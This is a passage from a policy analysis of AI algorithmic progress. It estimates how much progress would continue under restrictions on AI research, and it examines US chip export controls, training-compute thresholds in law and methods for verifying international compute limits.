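| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning method only | since 2018 | about 1.3× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Only gains that are equal at every scale | 2012–23 | 1.09× |

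The choice greatly affects how much of the growth in effective compute is attributed to algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold gain from algorithms accounts for 41 per cent of that growth, while a gain of 1.09 times accounts for 5 per cent. The lower figure understates what algorithms could contribute if compute stopped growing, because it leaves out the switch to the Transformer. A developer with a large but fixed amount of compute would still have gained a great deal from that switch, though only once.

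### The jump in 2026

None of these estimates covers 2026, when pretraining seems to have sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity record for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is called the loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

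This differs from algorithmic efficiency because loss also falls when developers use more compute or better text, and 13 loss figures cannot separate the causes. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) offered a mundane explanation for the sudden drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, so the drop may reflect two years of ordinary research reaching a finished model at once, followed by a quick increase in compute. If so, the earlier years were unusually slow, and the factor of seven overstates the change in the underlying pace of research.

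Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's models could therefore improve a lot between 2022 and 2025 while their loss barely moved. Even so, a jump this large is a reason not to project a smooth yearly rate from the past. Gundlach's team reached a similar view from their own data, in which long stretches of small refinements separated rare leaps.

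### Ten ingredients and where they came from

The fields and dates in the next table are the author's reading of the literature, and someone else could defend different ones. "Earlier work" is the year of the main idea that AI researchers drew on, and "AI version" is the year they published something close to today's method.

| Ingredient | What it does | Field of origin | Earlier work | AI version | Gap in years |
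|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | Adjusts a model slightly after each few examples | Statistics | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Backpropagation | Works out how much each parameter contributed to an error | Numerical analysis, control theory | 1970 | 1986 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains a model by rewarding good results | Psychology, control theory | 1957 | 1989 | 32 |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | Data compression | 1994 | 2016 | 22 |
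| Low-precision arithmetic | Uses numbers with fewer bits | Numerical computing | 1963 | 2015 | 52 |
| Diffusion models | Create images by removing noise step by step | Statistical physics | 1997 | 2015 | 18 |
| Memory-efficient attention | Reduces trips to slow memory | Computer systems | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| Mixture of experts | Activates only part of a network for each input | AI | 1991 | 2017 | 26 |
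| Attention | Lets a model weigh which other words matter | AI | 2014 | 2017 | 3 |
| Residual connections | Let signals skip layers, so that deep networks can learn | AI | 2015 | 2017 | 2 |

The median gap for the seven ingredients from outside AI is 22 years. Some of the gaps depend heavily on the starting point. Reinforcement learning takes its name and central idea from animal experiments at the start of the twentieth century, and counting from those would make its gap about 80 years. Engineers were already testing neural-network chips with low-precision numbers in the early 1990s, and counting from then would cut the gap for low-precision numbers to about 30 years.

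Byte-pair encoding was almost a finished method when AI researchers borrowed it. It compressed files by repeatedly replacing the most common pair of neighbouring symbols with a single new symbol. Machine translation researchers applied nearly the same procedure to words, so that a program could build rare words from familiar pieces.

The other outside ideas needed much more work. Physicists had mathematics for how a system moves gradually from one state to another, as when a drop of ink spreads through water. The inventors of diffusion models used it to turn pictures into random noise in small steps, then trained a neural network to undo each step. The physics didn't include the network or a way to train it, and it took about five more years for the pictures to rival those of other methods. FlashAttention, the memory-efficient method in the table, builds on work from the 1980s, when computer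 scientists learned to judge a program by how often it moves data between fast and slow memory. In 2022, AI researchers rearranged the attention calculation to move data less often and got exactly the same answers in less time.

Ideas from other fields therefore mostly reached AI as old, general tools, which people who knew neural networks well then adapted. That would help explain why AI papers mostly cite other computing papers.

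Seven out of ten is a poor measure of AI's overall dependence on other fields, because the table favours variety. Three of the seven come from elsewhere in computing, and would count as internal if AI included all of computer science. The answer also changes if we measure each advance by its share of growth. In the reconstruction by Gundlach's team, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which AI researchers invented, supplied 72 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023. But developers still train every Transformer with backpropagation and some form of stochastic gradient descent, so those two methods are close to essential even though they have added almost nothing to recent growth.

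### How much compute new algorithms need

Researchers have to test a new method before they can trust it, and tests take compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) calculated how much for 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, along with the speed of the hardware.

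These innovations often needed very little compute. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022. FlashAttention needed the equivalent of two or three H100s. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model across many chips, needed about 50, but only briefly, because it doesn't change the results of training and so could be checked without training whole models. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more than eight H100s. Capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would also have ruled out only about half of them.

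In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Larger tests would be easier to find, and tests are getting larger. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, total compute rose 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed rose 2.1-fold, both faster than price-performance improved. If the trend holds, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

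Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing power researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments or the later work that checks a method at full scale. The figures also omit secret methods and everything after pretraining. But they probably overstate how much computing power researchers needed, since a team with few chips would plan its experiments more carefully.

A larger problem is that half of the innovations may not bring half of the gains. Gundlach's team argue that a method whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so limits on compute would slow the discovery of such methods as well as their use. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text is a good example, since it made little difference until training runs became very large and took a series of expensive runs to find. The Transformer fits the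 argument poorly, because its inventors saw a clear advantage on eight old chips.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the "2023 level" in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is only 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, thousands of times less than the largest training runs use. Eight H100s running at 20 to 70 per cent of their peak speed would do that much computation in one to three months. A small group could therefore have observed most of the Transformer's measured advantage if it was willing to wait that long.

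Training a leading model with the new methods still takes a lot of computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1, while DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million on weaker chips, thanks partly to mixture of experts, low-precision arithmetic and a memory-saving form of attention. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if it is right, the training would have taken about 40 years on eight of the same chips.

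## How much AI progress would continue if only AI research were held back?

If a government stopped only AI research, AI would probably continue to progress at between a sixth and two-thirds of its present rate. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether companies would keep buying more chips every year without new methods to run on them. The figures in this section are the author's calculations from published growth rates. They measure progress by effective compute, which is only loosely related to what AI systems can do.

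### Splitting up the growth rate

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute grows each year by a factor of about 1.5 from better price-performance, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithmic efficiency. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10.

On a logarithmic scale the three add up:

ln 1.5 + ln 2.5 + ln 3 = 0.405 + 0.916 + 1.099 = 2.420

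Better chips account for 17 per cent of the growth (0.405/2.420), higher spending for 38 per cent and better algorithms for 45 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation with other published rates.

| Chips per dollar | Spending | Algorithms | Share from chips | Share from spending | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.5× | 3× | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 1.3× | 2.5× | 3× | 12% | 40% | 48% |
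| 1.5× | 2.5× | 2× | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5× | 2.5× | 6× | 13% | 29% | 58% |
| 1.5× | 3.3× | 3× | 15% | 44% | 41% |

The chip rate of 1.3 is based on the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, and the rate of 1.5 on all AI chips sold since 2023. The higher rate suits this question better because it leaves out the gains from using numbers with fewer bits, one of AI research's main contributions to chips. Most of the remaining gains come from chip-making and chip design, which a restriction on AI research would not cover.

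The rate for algorithms is the least certain of the three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the method and how much of the development process it includes. If chips improve 1.5 times a year and spending grows 2.5 times, the chips' share is 23 per cent at the lowest of these estimates and 11 per cent at the highest. At the older chip rate of 1.3, the share is 14 per cent if algorithms improve twofold a year and 9 per cent if they improve sixfold.

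### How long spending can keep growing

Several sources support an estimate that spending grows about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures for quarterly spending on AI chips imply growth of about 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and dividing this by 1.5 to account for better chips gives spending growth of 2.2-fold. The last row of the table uses 3.3 for spending because it fits the fivefold growth in compute for the largest training runs, but part of that growth comes from running the same chips for longer.

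None of these rates can last. Spending on AI chips had reached an annual rate of $240 billion by late 2025. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year for five more years, it would reach about $23 trillion a year, more than two-thirds of current American GDP. Growth in spending will therefore slow with or without a restriction. Local opposition may slow it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

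A restriction on research could slow spending too. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, investors fund most of the companies' spending. Investors are betting on better models, so some would leave if the law ruled out new methods. But bigger models built with old methods would still be better than today's, and companies would still want chips to serve existing customers.

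### The part that comes from other fields

Some of the gain from algorithms also comes from outside AI. Wahle and colleagues found that 18 per cent of the references in language-processing papers go to work outside computer science. If 18 per cent of algorithmic gains also came from outside computer science, that share would add 8 percentage points to the 17 from chips. Other fields would then account for about 25 per cent of the growth in effective compute, or 20 per cent using the older chip rate.

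This step is shaky because it treats a share of citations as a share of growth. Many of the cited findings are too old to add to this year's growth, so 18 per cent is probably too high. But if only language-processing papers count as AI, up to 60 per cent of their references are to work outside that field. Using 60 per cent instead of 18 would raise the total to 44 per cent, though much of that would come from other branches of AI.

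The next table applies the rates of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 to different kinds of restriction. "Algorithms from other fields" means 18 per cent of algorithmic growth measured on a logarithmic scale, which is growth of about 1.2-fold a year.

| What keeps growing | Effective compute per year | Share of present rate | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 11.3× | 100% | 180,000× |
| Chips, spending and algorithms from other fields | 4.6× | 63% | 2,000× |
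| Chips and spending | 3.8× | 55% | 740× |
| Chips and algorithms from other fields | 1.8× | 25% | 20× |
| Chips only | 1.5× | 17% | 8× |

The last column shows that a country could keep most of the present growth rate and still end up with a small fraction of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. Keeping 63 per cent of the rate for five years, for example, would leave it with about 1 per cent. The five-year figures are only for comparison, since spending is unlikely to grow at this pace for that long.

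A restriction would also slow the spread of abilities that AI already has. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed task by a factor of at least four each year. At that pace, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If only chips improved, by 1.5 times a year, the same drop in cost would take about 34 years.

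Multiplying the three rates also wrongly treats them as independent. For example, in the last section's thought experiment, the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scale added 39 per cent a year without any new research. Including that gain with those from chips and spending would raise the share of progress that survives a research ban from 55 to 68 per cent. The 55 per cent estimate could also be too high, because developers have needed new methods just to keep very large training runs stable. With today's methods, some of the extra computing power in much larger runs might be wasted.

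### What happens when a field's own research stops growing

Growth accounting can't show how one field's progress feeds back into another's. The spillover model of Pichler and colleagues can, at least in a simple form. In their example of two fields that draw equally on each other, knowledge grows 2.75 per cent a year in field 1 and 4.25 per cent in field 2. Suppose a law freezes field 1's research effort at its present level. The term for its own effort becomes zero, and the equations in per cent are:

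*g*₁ = 0 + 0.25(*g*₁ + *g*₂)

*g*₂ = 2.5 + 0.25(*g*₁ + *g*₂)

The two growth rates now add up to 5 per cent instead of 7, so field 1 grows at 1.25 per cent and field 2 at 3.75. Field 1 keeps 45 per cent of its old growth, all of which comes from research in field 2. Field 2's growth falls by half a percentage point, even though the law doesn't cover it.

AI would probably keep less than 45 per cent of the growth in its own knowledge, because it has been growing faster than the fields it draws on. If a field's effort stays flat and its neighbours' growth does not change, the model gives:

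growth of the frozen field = [*β*(1 − *W*) / (1 − *βW*)] × growth of its neighbours

As before, *W* is the field's self-citation share, and *β* is between 0.85 and 0.94. For language processing, *W* is 0.4 if only its own papers count and 0.82 if all of computer science does, which puts the bracket between 0.5 and 0.9. In the long run, the frozen field therefore grows at 50 to 90 per cent of its neighbours' pace, however fast it grew before. If AI knowledge had been growing 30 per cent a year and its neighbours' 5 per cent, AI would slow to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. Those two growth rates are invented, and the model is based on patent counts, which don't convert neatly into algorithmic efficiency. But any field that has been growing faster than the fields it draws on would slow in the same way.

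If the law stops AI research altogether, the answer is very different, because the equation multiplies research effort by knowledge. With zero effort, the field produces no new knowledge, however much neighbouring fields discover. In this model, outside knowledge makes researchers more productive but does not replace them. This fits the history of AI's borrowed methods, most of which AI researchers had to adapt before they worked. A complete and perfectly enforced ban would therefore also remove the 8 points attributed in the growth accounting to algorithms from other fields. Chips would be unaffected, since chip designers do not need AI researchers to adapt their work.

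Most laws would fall between a freeze and a complete stop. Pichler and colleagues set the exponent on research effort to 0.5 in their example, so a law that removed nine researchers in ten would cut the flow of new knowledge to about 32 per cent of its old level (the square root of 0.1 is 0.32). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same exponent for research computing power, so quadrupling it only doubles the pace of progress. Both exponents are assumptions chosen to illustrate a model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also expect progress to slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers, but they do not give a figure.

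### How quickly progress would fade under a freeze

Pichler's equation describes the long run, and lawmakers would want to know about the next few years. A standard growth model that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI can fill the gap. In this model, research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and each gain makes the next one harder. Let *g*₀ be today's growth rate of efficiency, and let *d* measure how fast ideas get harder, so that 1 per cent more efficiency lowers the growth rate by *d* per cent. If research effort stays at its present level, then after *t* years efficiency will have multiplied by:

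(1 + *d* × *g*₀ × *t*)^(1/*d*)

Threefold yearly growth makes *g*₀ equal to ln 3, or 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues think research effort has also roughly tripled each year. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while effort tripled, *d* must equal the percentage by which 1 per cent more effort raises the growth rate. So *d* is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the rate, and 0.5 if doubling the rate takes four times the effort.

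After five years of flat effort, algorithmic efficiency would be 6.5 times today's with *d* at 1, and 14 times with *d* at 0.5. Without the freeze it would be 243 times. The slowdown would be easy to miss at first, because algorithms would still improve 2.1- to 2.4-fold in the first year. By the fifth year the annual gain would fall to between 20 and 37 per cent. On the logarithmic scale, a freeze would preserve a third to a half of algorithmic progress over the five years. With the contributions of chips and spending included, overall progress would run at 70 to 76 per cent of the present rate if spending keeps growing, and 32 to 39 per cent if it doesn't. A freeze would therefore slow progress much less than a ban.

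### Can compute replace researchers?

How much a restriction on researchers would achieve also depends on whether a laboratory could make up for lost staff by buying more computing power. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. It says by how many per cent a firm raises its computing power per employee when wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. A common formula for combining the two is:

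research effort = (½*K*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*K* is the computing power used for research and *L* is research labour, each with a weight of one half. Suppose a laboratory loses some or all of its research labour but keeps its compute.

| *σ* | Effort left with a tenth of the labour | Effort left with no labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 32% |
| 1 | 32% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0% |
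| Close to 0 | 10% | 0% |

In this formula, labour is essential if *σ* is 1 or less. If *σ* is above 1, a laboratory could in principle continue its research with computers alone.

The only published attempt to measure *σ* for AI research from company data produced estimates at both ends of the table. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations of staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more computing power per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a *σ* of 2.58, meaning that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

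But experiments also need more computing power as the models under study grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, and estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this estimate does not differ significantly from zero. If *σ* were zero, adding labour without more experiments would achieve nothing.

The data are too thin to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm in every year. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, so little can be learned from it. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments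 and 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either result, but if the true ratio shifted over the decade, both could change.

Other evidence makes the extremes look unlikely. Barnett found that some innovations needed only a handful of chips, so some good research doesn't need near-frontier experiments, though the compute behind such innovations has been rising quickly. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They write that small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but that researchers can already extrapolate from small runs to some extent and may get better at it.

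### When AI does the research

The distinction between labour and compute is also blurring, because AI systems that run on chips now do part of the research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A law that limited only human researchers would therefore become less effective every month.

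AI agents can't yet fully replace people, though. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on computing. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The comparison relies on a single agent run on one task.

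The larger worry for growth accounting is that AI could begin to speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in human staff or computing power. They calculate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent, by spreading a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point has been rising.

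Chan and colleagues cite estimates that each 1 per cent increase in research effort has raised algorithmic efficiency by 1.2 to 1.9 per cent over time, after accounting for problems getting harder. In the scenario they describe, AI does all of the research, and progress speeds up if this value is above 1. If the value stayed in the estimated range and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold in about 18 months. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of exactly 1, at which progress would continue at a steady pace. Whether automated research would speed up therefore depends on a fairly small disagreement about noisy data.

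*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds spillovers between fields. In its model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce runaway growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this growth if automation spreads quickly enough. The result is weak evidence about what would happen, since the simulation extends recent trends well past anything yet observed.

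Bottlenecks can greatly limit such gains. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process. Suppose, for example, that research consists of tasks done one after another, AI finishes four-fifths of them instantly, and the rest take as long as before. The work then goes five times as fast, and no further improvement in those four-fifths will make it faster.

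Another limit is how many researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that make the same discovery contribute no more than one. Training runs take time, and a million AI researchers would have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and avoid duplication. Trammell calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology" and argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, those tools or researchers. If the tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress can still explode. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve only slightly, automation may make progress faster but steady. Nobody has measured which of these is the case.

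Trammell's argument also has a consequence for restrictions that he doesn't discuss. If a laboratory already had more researchers than it could use at once, a law that removed the surplus would not slow its research. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so cutting human staff would probably slow research today. Cutting AI agents at a laboratory with a million of them might have much less effect, because the last several hundred thousand may be adding little.

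The shares in the first table may understate how much progress a restriction on AI research would prevent, because they describe years when people did nearly all the research. If AI-assisted research pushed algorithmic gains to tenfold a year, algorithms would supply 64 per cent of the growth in effective compute instead of 45 per cent, and a ban that also covered AI agents would remove most of it.

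### The likely range, and why chips are different

According to the calculations, an effective ban on AI research would leave AI progressing at 17 per cent of its present rate if spending stopped growing, and at 68 per cent if spending growth continued and old methods kept gaining from scale. A middle case seems more likely than either. If spending grew 1.5-fold a year, as fast as price-performance, AI would progress at 34 per cent of its present rate. But some of that slowdown would have happened without a ban. If spending growth would have fallen to 1.5-fold anyway, the ban would leave AI with 42 per cent of the progress it would otherwise have made.

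Most of the range depends on what would happen to spending. The estimate for algorithms matters less, and the rate of chip progress and the contribution of other fields matter less still. More progress would continue if researchers evaded the ban, or if it only froze their number. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a ban would leave a smaller share of progress, because more of the future progress would have come from the banned research.

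Chips contribute only 9 to 23 per cent of yearly growth under these estimates. Algorithms could still advance if chips stopped improving, but without any chips, effective compute would fall to zero.

Even a limit on the number of chips could cost much more than the growth share implies. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI's capability depends on the quality of its algorithms, *A*, and its training compute, *T*:

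capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

In this model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose compute and algorithms both start at 100, giving a capability of 10,000. If compute rises to 400 and algorithms stay the same, capability quadruples. If both rise to 400, it increases 16-fold. If algorithms rise to 400 and compute stays at 100, capability does not change. In this example, freezing research halves progress on a logarithmic scale, and freezing compute stops it.

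Real AI development is probably less lopsided. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because compute kept growing, and that they would look for methods suited to small runs if that growth stopped. But they would need chips for that search too. If experiments take up about 90 per cent of a leading laboratory's research compute, losing chips would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training of models.

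## How well do limits on chips and computing power hold?

China has about a seventh of the computing power of the United States, partly because of American export rules, yet its AI models are only six to nine months behind. Legal thresholds on training compute become outdated faster than export rules do. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve every year, so more developers can afford a fixed number of FLOP and can train better models with it.

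### The rules in force in December 2026

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips from the United States to China. The rules define "advanced" mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832 (Introl, *BIS Reverses Course*). IFP, an American think tank, puts this at almost ten times the level where the controls begin.

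The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, relaxed its chip rules in January 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials still presume they will refuse licenses for most faster chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

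| Chip | Maker | TPP | American rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 8,000 | None, since a Chinese company makes it |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,832 | Case by case |
| MI325X | AMD | 20,800 | Case by case |
| B300 | Nvidia | 54,000 | Presumption of denial |

The Ascend and B300 figures come from multiplying the chips' 4-bit speeds by four. So a Chinese company with a licence can buy a chip twice as fast as Huawei's best, but not the chip that is nearly seven times as fast. China's government also limits imports. In August 2026 it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s. The US allows each company up to 100,000 H200s, but each must keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

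Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS (2026) announced a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round the limits, and it took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Data centres that work as a single system count together towards this threshold.

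The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears buyers there will pass chips on to China. It also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

Other export rules cover the machines that make chips, including the EUV lithography machines that grew out of X-ray optics and fusion research. BIS also claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, traces this legal tool to the first Trump administration. Officials used it in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the Biden administration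 later extended it from one company to a whole country.

Laws on training compute place duties on developers once the FLOP used to train a model pass a threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts the compute for any later training of the same model. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same number. None of these laws forbids training runs, however large, though drafts of an international agreement on superintelligence would forbid some.

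### What happens to a fixed FLOP limit

A FLOP limit is a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so the cost of reaching it falls as chips get cheaper. If price-performance improves by a factor *r* each year, the cost of a fixed training run falls *n*-fold in ln *n* / ln *r* years. At 1.3 times a year, the rate for the leading supercomputers, the cost halves in 2.6 years and falls tenfold in about nine. At 1.5 times a year, the rate for all AI chips since 2023, it halves in 1.7 years and falls tenfold in under six.

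Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and does at most 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of that speed for four years and is then replaced, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses up the working lives of about 800 chips, which cost $32 million. Servers, electricity and failed experiments would add a lot to the cost. Even so, many companies can already afford to cross the American thresholds, and the cost of the chips would fall to about $3 million sometime between 2032 and 2035. California's legislators partly allowed for this by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

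Supply is growing even faster than prices are falling. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, a training run of a given size will take up a tenth of its current share of capacity in less than two years. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips that Nvidia will make in 2026 could together complete almost eight 10²⁶-FLOP training runs a day.

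Better algorithms are a separate problem because they let developers build more capable models without crossing the limit. To keep the most capable permitted model at the same level, a government would have to lower the limit as fast as algorithms improve. The next table shows how far a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Limit after two years | Limit after five years |
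|---|---|---|
| 1.09× | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²³ |

The first row counts only gains that are equal at every scale, and the last uses the most common estimate. The result of a real cap would probably fall in between, since many improvements help only as models get bigger. But if the last row is right, the limit after five years would be so low that a training run just above it would need only about $35,000 worth of chips. A law written for a handful of large companies would then cover universities and small start-ups. The AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to update its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but a lower threshold would still cover these smaller organizations.

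Training compute also leaves out the computing that reasoning models do when answering a question, so two models with the same training compute can differ widely in ability. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of pretraining runs as a stand-in for risk and expect that governments may later need to regulate post-training and the running of models instead.

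### Checking that nobody exceeds the limit

Scher and Thiergart describe how countries could verify compliance with a shared limit on training runs. Inspectors would find the AI chips, rule out sites too small for a large run, and check what the remaining sites are doing. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres because few companies make the chips.

Small sites are getting harder to leave out of inspections as developers learn to spread one training run over several places, and inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to do 10²⁶ FLOP, but twenty such sites working together with no loss of efficiency would need about a month.

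To check the larger sites, inspectors could use "compute accounting". The owner keeps a record of what the chips did, the inspectors rerun a sample of the work, and the owner shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Rerunning the work requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, and none exists yet. A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering users but not for training a large model.

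Most of these methods need years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart, though inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres and counting chips. Export controls make the task easier, because fewer governments have to agree to inspections if only a few countries have many chips.

### How much computing power China has

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) provides the best public evidence on a single site. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia and used the size and number of its cooling units to estimate how much power the computers could draw. Four buildings have enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them appear to be running. They then used sales records to infer which chips were probably inside.

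The estimate for the Horinger data centre in China is about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together equal 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

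Even this smaller site could do 10²⁶ FLOP in three to ten weeks, running at 20 to 70 per cent of peak speed. So the export rules haven't kept Chinese companies below the thresholds in American law. They do limit how far above those thresholds a Chinese company can go, and how many other things it can do at the same time.

Production figures give a broader view of a country's computing power than a single site does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in computing power Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent within the uncertainty range.

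CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's output that year, so Nvidia would have to grow almost eightfold in a year for the claim to hold.

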